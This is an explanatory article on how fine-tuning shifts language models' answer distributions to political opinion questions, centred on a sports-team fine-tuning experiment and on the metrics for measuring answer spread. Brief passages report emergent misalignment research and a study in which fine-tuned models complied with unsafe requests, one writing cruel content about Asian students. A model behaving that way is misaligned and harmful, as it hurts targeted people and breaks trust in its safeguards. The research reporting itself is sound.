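# How Fine-Tuning Changes a Language Model's Answers to Opinion Questions

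## Answer distributions, fine-tuning and the two meanings of "base model"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots in several stages, and anyone with a copy of the finished model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. People fine-tune models to write in a house style or handle the vocabulary of a trade. The effects can extend beyond the subject of the data, though people mostly expect them to stay close to it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model only on the names of favourite sports teams, and its answers to political questions became more spread out.

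To interpret a result like that, readers need to know what the paper counts as a model's "answer" and what training the model had already had. Papers differ on both, and they often use the same words to describe different training.

### From a question to an answer distribution

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single digits. Qwen2.5, a family of openly released models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Given a prompt, a model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

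If the prompt asks for a single letter, the first token of the reply is the whole answer. A researcher can then read off the probability of "A" or "B" without generating any text. The same works for "yes" and "no", or for a digit from 0 to 9. Some probability always goes to tokens that aren't answers, so the researcher discards those and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is the model's answer distribution for that question.

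In an invented example, a model gives 30% probability to A, 18% to B, 9% to C, 3% to D and 10% to E, where E means "refused", and spreads the other 30% over unrelated tokens. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) treat refusals separately from the real options. A to D total 60%, so their rescaled probabilities are 50, 30, 15 and 5%. The refusal rate is E's 10% divided by the 70% given to A to E, or about 14%.

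That work also produced OpinionQA, a dataset that many later experiments reuse. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it. For each question, the shares of people who chose each option form a human answer distribution, which researchers can compare with the model's. The questions are in English and about American life. Santurkar and colleagues intend the dataset as a probe and warn developers against treating it as a score to maximise, since a model that matched the US public exactly might not be what anyone wants.

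First-token probabilities have faults, including a bias towards options in particular positions. Some researchers therefore let the model write freely and have a second model sort the replies into categories. This also gives a distribution, but they have to estimate it from samples.

### Spread and shift in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a model almost always answers 5 to a question with answers from 0 to 9. Fine-tuning two copies of it on different data spreads one copy's answers over more of the scale and shifts the other's higher or lower.

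| Model | Answer distribution | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Total variation distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 2% on 4, 97% on 5, 1% on 6 | 4.99 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Widened | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% on 3 to 7 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.57 |
| Shifted | 2% on 7, 97% on 8, 1% on 9 | 7.99 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Entropy measures spread. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, then

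$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

For the starting model, the three terms are 0.043 (for the 97%), 0.113 (for the 2%) and 0.066 (for the 1%), which add up to 0.22 bits. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. With ten options, its maximum is $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits, when all are equally likely.

Variance, $\sum_i p_i (i-\mu)^2$ with $\mu$ the mean, also measures spread, but unlike entropy it depends on how far apart the answers are. The two measures can therefore rank two models in opposite orders. A model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 has an entropy of 1 bit, less than half the widened model's, but a variance of 20.25, about seventeen times the widened model's.

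Neither measure registers the shift in the last row of the table. For that one needs a comparison between two distributions. Total variation distance adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The starting and widened models differ by 0.10, 0.18, 0.57, 0.19 and 0.10 on answers 3 to 7. These differences sum to 1.14, and the distance between the models is half that, 0.57. The shifted model shares no answers with the starting model, so its distance from the starting model is 1, the maximum.

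Total variation has a blind spot, though. Had the peak moved from 5 to 6 instead of to 8, the distance would still have been 0.97. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point with survey options: if everyone in a population answers "a great deal", total variation treats a model that answers "a fair amount" as no closer to them than one that answers "not at all". They use Wasserstein distance instead, the least amount of probability-times-distance that turns one distribution into the other. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, report both measures and compute the Wasserstein distance from running totals:

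$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_i \Big|\sum_{j\le i}(p_j - q_j)\Big|.$$

On this measure, moving the peak to 6 gives a distance of 1 from the starting distribution, and moving it to 8 gives a distance of 3. The widened model's distance is only 0.77.

Someone chatting with these models would easily notice the difference. When asked the same question twice, the starting model gives the same answer about 94% of the time. The shifted model repeats its answer exactly as often, but its usual answer is a different number. The widened model repeats its answer only 26% of the time. Describing both copies as "less stable than the original" would hide this difference.

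### Pretraining, post-training and LoRA

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, 18 trillion tokens in the case of Qwen2.5. The developer runs the network on the beginning of a document, compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers, often billions of them) to make that token more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a forum argument is hard to predict without some model of the people arguing, so a network that predicts well has to represent many different writers and characters. They call these characters personas.

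Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same method as pretraining but trains on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$. If 70% of the training answers to a question are "yes" and 30% are "no", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, so in principle SFT copies the proportions in its data.

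Preference optimization works from comparisons. For each prompt there is a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out three versions. In PPO, the older method, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. DPO does without the reward model and minimises

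$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one answer always wins, this loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, which is one way for a distribution to end up concentrated. SimPO drops the frozen copy as well. A further method, GRPO, samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for training against a reward model built from people's judgements.

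Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most of the small experiments on opinions use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices whose width is called the rank, so that an input $x$ gives $W_0x + BAx$. A weight matrix in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288 and hold about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 correction to it needs only 49,152. Over the whole model, the trainable part can be as small as 0.01% of the original. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model initially behaves exactly like the original.

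Even so small a correction can have a broad effect, because the term $BAx$ applies to every input, including political questions, whatever the training data was about. LoRA does not appear to be the source of the odd results. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on survey answers with a partisan imbalance, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights. Both versions exaggerated the imbalance, and adjusting all the weights exaggerated it more on average.

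### Two things called a "base model"

Marks and colleagues use "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained, as do Santurkar and colleagues. Terry uses it for the model the experiments started from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. That model had already gone through SFT on over a million examples, then DPO, then GRPO, and when asked to justify its ratings it tended to begin "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or feelings". Bhatia and colleagues use the phrase in both senses within a few pages, for the purely pretrained models at the start of their experiments and for the reference model in PPO, which by that stage has normally had SFT.

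From here on, a *pretrained model* has had no post-training, and a *starting model* is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. An *assistant model* has had post-training to follow instructions and converse, and it can also be a starting model. A *fine-tuned variant* is a copy of the starting model after further training on a chosen dataset.

How to interpret a change in spread depends on this distinction. A pretrained model that continues an interview is predicting what some unspecified person would say, and since people differ, a wide answer distribution may be a good prediction. An assistant model answers as one character, with habits its developers trained into it, often including professed neutrality. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that this single character makes assistant models' simulated survey answers so uniform, though they leave open a simpler explanation, that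 post-training lowers entropy without changing the persona. Either way, "post-training narrows answers" and "fine-tuning widened the answers" can both be true, because the first compares an assistant with the pretrained model it came from, while the second may compare an assistant before and after further fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters whether fine-tuning starts from the pretrained or the assistant version of a model. They used OpinionQA questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, built eleven training sets ranging from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers, and ran the same training from both versions of three models. Their score is the share of answers matching the Democratic majority, out of those that match either party's majority. After SFT, the scores from the two starting points differed by 0.02 on average and never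 by more than 0.07. They differed more after DPO or GRPO, especially where Republican answers dominated the data. The training covered the content of these questions, so SFT more or less supplied the answers, and the results don't show how much the starting point matters for questions the data didn't cover.

Recent pretrained models have also been trained on plenty of assistant-like text, despite what the definition suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family whose pretraining is followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning. The paper still calls the result a base model. Qwen2.5's pretraining data includes synthetic text that an earlier Qwen assistant wrote. Some assistant habits may well appear, therefore, before post-training begins.

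### Three kinds of instability

Suppose a model answers 5 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. Perhaps its answer distribution for a single prompt is wide, and the software happened to draw a different token each day. Entropy or variance measures this kind of spread.

A model's answer can change with the wording of the question. For example, it can put 97% on 5 for one phrasing and 97% on 8 for another, with an entropy of 0.22 bits each time. Liu and colleagues tried five prompt formats on three assistant models. When the options were in reverse order, the models chose a different option than under the other formats on about half the questions. From here on, "consistency" means how similar a model's answers stay across rewordings and related questions.

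The two answers may also have come from two fine-tuned variants made with the same data and settings but different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains that with LoRA, the seed sets the initial values of $A$ and the order of the training examples. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models with three seeds each and scored them on 32 cognitive biases, such as the effect of framing on a choice. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but averaging over seeds recovered the direction of most of them.

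The random seed appears to affect opinions less than cognitive biases. When Liu and colleagues repeated their partisan training with three seeds, the typical standard deviation of the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 depending on the model and the training method. But that score averages over many questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) separates the variance of an overall score from agreement on individual inputs (which it calls "consistency", in yet another sense), and two runs can have the same overall score while disagreeing on individual inputs. An experiment that reports how one variant answers nine questions could therefore get different answers if the training were repeated with another seed.

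Confusing the three produces false findings. Averaging the two phrasings above gives a distribution with nearly half its weight on 5, nearly half on 8, and an entropy of 1.22 bits. This makes the model look unsure, although it was confident under each wording.

### What "opinion" means for a model

Santurkar and colleagues write of "LM opinions" for brevity. They say in a footnote that they don't regard models as having opinions of their own, and that the answers reflect the opinions of the people involved in making the model. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as something latent behind its responses, but they compute it as an average over answers, which gives the probabilities that the model's replies to questions on, say, immigration support it, oppose it or stay neutral.

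For now, the terms used here refer only to that observable part. A model's *opinion* on a question is the pattern in its answers to it, and a *stated value* is a pattern across its answers to several questions on one subject. Such a pattern could come from a simple rule like a thermostat's, an imitation of some writer or a settled belief, and the definitions don't favour any of these explanations.

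## The sports-team experiment: wider answers to political questions

Terry wanted to know whether a language model that learned to favour a region's sports teams would also pick up the region's politics. A model that favoured teams from the US coasts might become more liberal, and one that favoured teams from the South might become more conservative. As a precedent, Terry cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer with nineteenth-century bird names, and it then answered questions on other subjects as though it were the nineteenth century.

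The political answers of both fine-tuned variants changed a good deal, but mostly in the same way, and not towards either party. The experiment is small, and more than one explanation fits the results.

### Training data and questions

Terry started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and wrote two datasets for it. In every example, the question is "What's your favorite sports team?" and the whole reply is a team's name. The coastal dataset has 98 replies and the Southern one has 99. Both include professional teams and teams from nationally known colleges. Each college sport counts separately, so "Clemson football", "Clemson basketball" and "Clemson baseball" are three examples.

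Clemson is in South Carolina, which is both Southern and coastal. Terry doesn't say whether the coastal list leaves out coastal Southern states. If it includes them, the two lists could share many teams, and that alone would make the two variants more alike.

Terry trained one variant on each dataset, using LoRA with rank 32, four passes over the data (epochs) and a learning rate of 0.0002, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Each variant trained on fewer than 400 question-and-answer pairs, counting repeats.

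The test consisted of nine questions that Terry had registered in advance. Eight asked how much the model supported something, on a scale from 0 to 9:

- gay marriage
- ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency
- abortion
- the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms
- immigration
- spending taxpayers' money on social welfare
- the Democratic Party
- the Republican Party

The ninth was about how big a problem climate change is. Each prompt ended with an instruction to give only a number, and Terry capped the reply at one token.

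Terry ran the models through a commercial service that returns the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, and rescaled those five to add up to 1. Besides the other problems with first-token probabilities, this hides some of the spread. A model that gave all ten digits 10% each would appear to give five digits 20% each, with an entropy of 2.32 bits instead of 3.32. The true widening may therefore be larger than reported.

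### Wider answers without a partisan direction

The starting model put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions, and more than 99% for five of them. With five visible tokens, entropy is at most 0.39 bits when one digit has 95% of the probability, and at most 0.10 bits when it has 99%.

Both variants' answers were more widely distributed than the starting model's. On some questions they spread out around the starting model's usual digit, and on others the centre moved by several points. Terry's list of the variants' "radical" answers includes both 0 and 9 on abortion for the coastal variant, and both 0 and 7 on the Democratic Party for the Southern variant. It's hard to think of a political outlook that would produce both answers in either pair.

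Terry found no clear tilt to the left or the right. Both variants supported the Second Amendment, a conservative position in the US, more than the starting model did, but they also supported abortion, a liberal one. They usually resembled each other more than they resembled the starting model, and Terry considers the hypothesis falsified.

Some apparent shifts may really be wider spread. The starting model's usual answer on gay marriage was 9, the top of the scale, so its answers could only spread downwards. Suppose a variant gave 9 half the time, 8 a fifth of the time, and 7, 5 and 1 a tenth of the time each. Its average would be 7.4, which looks like a conservative drift of more than a point and a half, although 9 would still be its most likely answer. An answer that starts near the middle can spread both ways and keep the same average. Averages can therefore mislead when answers start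 at the end of the scale, but spread can't explain every change, since some of the centres moved several points.

### Asking the models for reasons

Terry then asked the variants to explain their radical answers. The method was to insert the number into the conversation as though the model had just given it, and then ask, "Please elaborate on why you chose that number." Terry collected 50 replies for each answer and had the starting model sort them into five categories:

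- **Justification:** a coherent defence of the number. Defending a 1 on gay marriage, the Southern variant wrote, "The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage".
- **Reversal:** a statement that the number was a mistake, such as "My response should have been a 9".
- **Contradiction:** an argument that fits a different number, such as "Marriage equality is a basic human right" after a 1.
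- **Non-answer:** something on the topic that doesn't explain the number. Asked about a 0 for the Democratic Party, the Southern variant replied "Pragmatic Republicans".
- **Incoherent:** random or off-topic text. The coastal variant explained a 9 on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

The first three examples all come from the same variant explaining the same answer of 1 on gay marriage. The variant defended the answer, retracted it or argued against it, depending on which tokens the software randomly drew.

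The coastal variant was more often incoherent than the Southern one, and even its coherent replies justified its answers less often. Terry also asked all three models about three ordinary answers: 9 on gay marriage, 5 on social welfare and 5 on the Republican Party. The starting model almost always justified these. The variants' replies fell into the categories in about the same proportions as they had for their radical answers, so their trouble wasn't limited to positions that are awkward to defend. If fine-tuning had only given them some unusual opinions, one would expect them to explain the usual ones as well as before.

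This part of the experiment lacks a comparison, though. Terry inserted the number, so a variant might have had to defend an answer it would rarely have given by itself, and taking back such an answer is reasonable. The starting model only had to explain its own usual answers, so nobody knows how often it would have taken back a 1 on gay marriage. It might well have done so nearly every time. The incoherent replies are better evidence of a change, since an inserted number doesn't explain a reply about tacos.

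The percentages are also rough, because with 50 replies per answer, the standard error of a category's share can reach 7 percentage points. The starting model was also the judge, so it sorted its own explanations as well as the variants'.

### How settled the starting model's answers were

It isn't clear that the model had stable political views in any interesting sense before fine-tuning. When it justified a rating, it tended to write that it had no opinions, yet it rated gay marriage 9 on a scale from 0 to 9. It rated social welfare and the Republican Party 5, which is about as close to neutral as the scale allows. If it had consistently declined to take sides, it would have rated gay marriage near the middle too.

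The one-token limit hides this conflict because it leaves no room for a disclaimer. The model has to answer with a digit, and the disclaimer appears only when someone asks for reasons. The 95% figure therefore measures how predictable the digit is for one exact prompt. A settled judgement about gay marriage would produce that result, but so would a trained habit of answering "9" to questions of this form.

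The forced answers of Terry's variants became less predictable. The experiment can't show whether the variants also lost a view, because Terry used only one wording per question. Liu and colleagues' test with reversed options shows how much answers can depend on the format.

### Learning to voice opinions at all

Terry suggests that the variants learned to express opinions. Every training example is a request for a preference followed by a flat answer, whereas the starting model usually denied having preferences.

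Explaining the wider political answers requires a further assumption, perhaps that training moved the model away from the neutral assistant persona and towards that of some person with opinions. The data doesn't specify whose opinions, so the model might fall back on the variety of people in its pretraining text. Since people disagree about abortion, its answers would spread out. This would also explain why the variants resemble each other, because both datasets train the model to give opinions equally well.

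The extra step is necessary because the starting model already answered with numbers, and on gay marriage it gave the most emphatic one available. Its one-token reply never included a disclaimer, so dropping the disclaimer wouldn't by itself change which digit it gave.

The variants' explanations only partly fit this account. If the model had taken on the persona of someone who rates gay marriage at 1, its later replies should have stayed in character. Sometimes they did, as in the justification quoted above. But the reversals and contradictions suggest that the digit often wasn't tied to a persona that lasted into the next reply. Learning to voice opinions may still have helped widen the range of digits, but it doesn't account for the nonsensical explanations.

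### Damaged coherence

A simpler possibility is that the training damaged the model. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during later training catastrophic forgetting. Such damage would be consistent with Terry's findings that the model gave less predictable digits and worse explanations, and that it explained ordinary answers as badly as radical ones.

Short training replies may be part of the problem, since the variants were trained only on answers a few words long and then had to write an explanation. The phrase "Pragmatic Republicans" even has the form of a team name.

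Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, saw something similar in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta. Jo trained it on part of a dataset from *Family Feud*, a television game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers in a survey of 100 people. The answers are a word or two long. After this training, the model's jokes regularly stopped before the punchline, and about a third of its short stories broke off early. Jo thinks the model had learned to produce the end-of-reply marker too soon.

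Jo's model otherwise stayed coherent. When asked how it was, it still described itself as a language model without emotions, so training on short human answers doesn't always remove that disclaimer. However, Jo's training answers were about what people in general would name, while Terry's were about what the model itself liked.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that other narrowly fine-tuned models also give contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The misaligned models in that work follow recipes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other situations. The comparison is loose because naming a favourite team isn't a bad habit, but the finding shows that self-contradiction isn't limited to models trained on sports data.

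If damage is the cause, it may have come from training for too long. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models from 8 to 671 billion parameters and saved copies at intervals during fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task. In a second set of experiments with medical data, stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in 67% of cases. Terry's task was much easier than writing code, since it had only one question and any team on the list was a good answer. The model could have learned it within the first pass or so, and the remaining passes may have changed the weights without teaching it much more.

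The evidence from the learning rate is inconclusive. Terry's rate is fairly high compared with some similar work, but Liu and colleagues used the same rate for supervised fine-tuning, with three passes over up to 2,500 examples. Their models still gave option numbers that roughly followed the proportions of opinions in the data. That test didn't require explanations, so it can't show whether the models' longer replies got worse.

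The resemblance between the two variants is the hardest result to explain as damage. If training had disturbed the political answers at random, the coastal and Southern variants should have ended up with different distributions. Instead, their distributions were similar, including a similar shift on the Second Amendment. Something the two runs had in common must have moved them in the same direction.

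### The sports content

They had sport in common. Pretraining text contains a lot about American sports fans, so training a model to name favourite teams might lead it to answer as a typical fan would, whatever the region. Terry does not rule this out.

On this account, the answers should move towards the views that the pretraining data associates with fans. More support for the Second Amendment might fit some people's picture of a fan, and more support for abortion probably fits fewer people's. We can't learn much from either change without knowing how a "typical fan" in that data would answer. The account also doesn't easily explain why the answers are wider, unless the imagined fan is very vague.

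The experiment gave less support to the regional part of the hypothesis. It gives little reason to believe that these team names carried regional politics into the model, though it doesn't rule out that other names could. A list of teams may be too weak a political signal, especially if the lists overlap. One-sided training on economics, a stronger signal, moved a model's answers in the same political direction on most other subjects in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). Terry thinks a better training setup might still have produced the expected result.

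### Ninety-nine answers to one question

The model might also have learned to spread its probability over many answers, and then done the same on other questions. Terry doesn't discuss this possibility, which is an inference from how supervised fine-tuning works. The data pairs one question with about 99 different answers, and nothing in the question indicates which answer comes next, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them.

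Supervised fine-tuning in principle copies the proportions in its data, so if $N$ answers each appear once, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of $1/N$. That minimum is $\ln N$, or about 4.6 nats for 99 answers. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Longer training can't reduce the average loss further unless the model has some other clue to which answer comes next.

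If the model treated the sports question as it had treated the political ones, with 95% of its probability on one team and the remaining 5% shared equally by the other 98, its loss would be about 7.5 nats. Training therefore strongly pushes the model away from giving a single confident answer.

Much of the spread falls on the first token, which Terry measured in the political questions. In an invented list of 33 colleges with three sports each, choosing the college accounts for $\ln 33$, or 3.5 nats, and choosing the sport for only $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats.

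This would explain several of the results. The two datasets have almost the same number of answers, so they would widen the political distributions by similar amounts, and neither would favour a party. It might also contribute to the damage. Once the model has reached the even spread, the pulls from the 99 answers cancel out on average, but each example still pulls the weights towards its own team. At a high enough learning rate, the weights would keep moving back and forth for as long as training continued.

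The inference has two parts, that conflicting answers spread out a model's responses to the training questions, and that the spread carries over to other questions. There is good evidence for the first. Liu and colleagues scored their models' confidence as

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $k$ options. A score of 1 means certainty, and 0 means that all options are equally likely. After supervised fine-tuning on answers from only one party, confidence was nearly 1. When half the answers came from each party, it fell below 0.25. On average over their training methods, confidence also fell near an even mix on questions that the training data hadn't covered. Those questions came from the same polls and had the same format, so this is only a short step from the training data.

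In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) set out to make assistant models better at producing random output. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Llama-2-13B-chat gave 5 more than 60% of the time. LoRA training towards an even spread raised the entropy of its answers from 1.07 to 2.29 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30.

They then trained three models on five kinds of task, such as picking a random fruit or a random date, and tested them on a sixth. Entropy on the sixth kind rose substantially for all three models. Answers also became more varied in made-up biographies, which weren't in the training data. Before training, Llama-2 gave 1985 as the birth year in 764 of 1,000 biographies, and afterwards in 211. Its scores on a general test of writing and reasoning hardly changed, so a model can give more varied answers without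 its replies turning into nonsense.

But almost all of those prompts asked for something random, so the models may have learned only to answer randomly when asked to. Neither opinion questions nor Terry's training question ask for randomness, so Terry's experiment more directly tests whether the habit reaches opinions. That experiment alone can't show that the habit was the cause, however.

Jo's experiments don't involve requests for randomness, and their results are mixed. In one of them, Jo trained the same 1B model on OpinionQA so that its probabilities for the answer letters would match the shares of the US public that chose each option. This brought the model closer to the human answers on questions outside the training set, where the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But the training also made the model less sure of facts. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of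 knowledge in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, entropy rose and the share of correct answers fell in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo plotted.

The *Family Feud* training had the opposite effect on MMLU, lowering entropy and increasing the number of correct answers, even though its targets were also spread out. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 of the 100 people surveyed said magazines, 43 said newspapers, and a few gave other answers. That distribution has an entropy of about 1.3 bits, compared with about 1.5 for Jo's sample question from OpinionQA, on how much priority to give education spending. Two examples don't establish an average, but they make it unlikely that the spread of the targets alone determines how training affects answers on other tasks.

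Jo suspects that the answer format matters, because OpinionQA and MMLU both require the model to choose a letter. Training it to spread probability across the letters in one could make it do the same in the other. Consistent with this, the OpinionQA training did not visibly change the model's free-form replies. Terry's training answers were short names and the test answers were digits, which is closer to the *Family Feud* case, where entropy fell.

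The explanation might still hold because the two datasets differ. The *Family Feud* data contains hundreds of questions, each with its own popular answers, so a model can lower its loss by fitting its answers to the question. Terry's data has only one question, so it doesn't reward this. This difference is a plausible reason for the different results, but nobody has tested it. For now, the spread-out target may well explain part of the widening, but Jo's second result counts against treating it as a general rule.

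### Variation between training runs

Terry trained each variant once, so some of the results could be accidents of the random seed. The most direct measurement of seed effects for ordinary fine-tuning data comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), who studied compliance with unsafe requests rather than opinions in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless collections of general instructions and answers, repeated each training run with five seeds, and scored every model by the share of the same 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

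A Llama model trained for four epochs scored between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of that spread could come from random sampling in the replies. But if each of the 440 results were an independent weighted coin toss with odds matching those scores, five repetitions would typically span only about 0.05, so the seeds probably contributed too. This was the largest gap among many comparisons, however, which makes it more likely that chance widened it.

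Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each without retraining them. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models. One fine-tuned Llama, asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, rebuked the user the first time and complied the second. Terry's Southern variant similarly switched positions on its answer of 1 to the gay marriage question.

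Opinion scores seem to be steadier. In Liu and colleagues' partisan training, the standard deviation between seeds was typically 0.02 to 0.04 for supervised fine-tuning alone. But averaging makes such scores steadier, and Terry's nine separate answers were not averaged.

The widening appeared on every question in both variants, so it's unlikely to be an accident of one run. The two variants also partly replicate each other, since their data differs only in the team names, although Terry doesn't report the seeds and both runs may have used the same one. The finding that the coastal variant was more incoherent is much less secure. It compares one run with another, and a new seed could plausibly reverse it, so it may not reflect any effect of the coastal teams.

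### Control runs

The experiment's main gap is the lack of a third dataset unrelated to regional sports. Without one, it's impossible to say which feature of the training mattered. Fraser and colleagues included a control of this kind by having one starting model write its own answers to the training questions, then fine-tuning it on those answers. The model's compliance with unsafe requests changed far less than after training on answers written by people, and with one of the two datasets it even fell slightly after the first epoch. Fine-tuning itself was therefore not the main cause in their case, so the cause was probably the new content or style of the answers.

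*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the same kind of control. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, mainly because the model trains on text it has just produced.

A few small datasets of about 99 examples each would help a lot with the sports experiment. The table shows the expected result for the political answers if only one explanation were true.

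| Training data | Voicing opinions | Damaged coherence | Sports content | Spread-out target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite team, with the same team every time | Wider | Wider | Wider | Unchanged |
| 99 different preferences (colour, season, soup), one answer each | Wider | Wider | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "Name a town", with 99 different answers | Unchanged | Wider | Unchanged | Wider |
| The starting model's own replies to the team question | Unchanged | Little change | Unchanged | Unchanged |

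In the first row, the model can learn to repeat one team name within a few steps, after which the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. It would then be damaged less than Terry's variants, so an unchanged result could mean either that the spread-out target was responsible for the widening or that the training changed this model too little. Saving copies of all the models throughout training would help distinguish these possibilities. If the political answers widen before the explanations start to deteriorate, damage probably didn't cause the widening.

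More than one explanation may be true. If so, the sizes of the changes matter more than whether a change occurs. Each dataset would need several seeds. A dataset that looks neutral also may not be neutral. Even the "balanced" economics data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* left models to the right of where they had started.

Some of the most useful checks need no new training. One could ask Terry's existing variants how many legs a spider has. If the probability of "8" has dropped too, the widening has little to do with politics or opinions, and damage or a general habit of spreading out becomes the better explanation. If it hasn't dropped, the change is more specific to questions of preference, as Terry suspected. One could also insert a 1 on gay marriage as the starting model's answer, which it never gave, and ask it 50 times to explain that answer. This would show how many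 of the variants' reversals and contradictions come from the inserted number.

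## Measuring how sure a model is of an answer

Terry calculated how certain each model was from the five most likely first tokens of its reply. Counting written replies instead might have made the same models look more or less certain. Researchers have four main ways to get an answer distribution, and these methods sometimes give different results for the same model.

### Four ways to get a distribution

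Reading first-token probabilities takes one run of the model per prompt and involves no sampling error. Its weakness is that some of the probability goes to tokens other than the answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models for a random whole number and recorded the "valid mass", which is the total probability of a bare, valid number. With numbers from 1 to 30, the valid mass of most assistant models was between 21% and almost 100%, but the lowest were below 1%. Rescaling the answer probabilities to sum to 1 hides this, because the rescaled distribution doesn't show whether it describes nearly every reply or one in a thousand.

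When a service returns only the few most likely tokens, the researcher must also decide how to score an option that isn't among them. Suppose it returns A at 70%, B at 20%, "The" at 5%, "I" at 2% and C at 1%, and option D is missing. Rescaling only the visible options gives D zero. Santurkar and colleagues instead give a missing option the smaller of the leftover probability (2% here) and the smallest returned probability (1%), so D gets 1%. On scales that go up to 10, the token "1" may be the whole answer or the start of "10". Ansari therefore multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops after it.

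Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. It works even when a service doesn't report probabilities, but the estimates are noisy. With 100 replies, the standard error of an answer's share can reach 5 percentage points, and an answer with a true probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing. The results also depend on the temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. At 0, it takes the most likely token, so a model split 51 to 49 between two answers looks as certain as one split 99 to 1.

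Sampling and first-token probabilities give nearly the same results if the prompt fixes the reply format firmly enough. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) showed four models three examples of single-letter answers before each survey question. The first-token distributions and the counts from 100 replies had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. They limit this conclusion to questions with fixed options.

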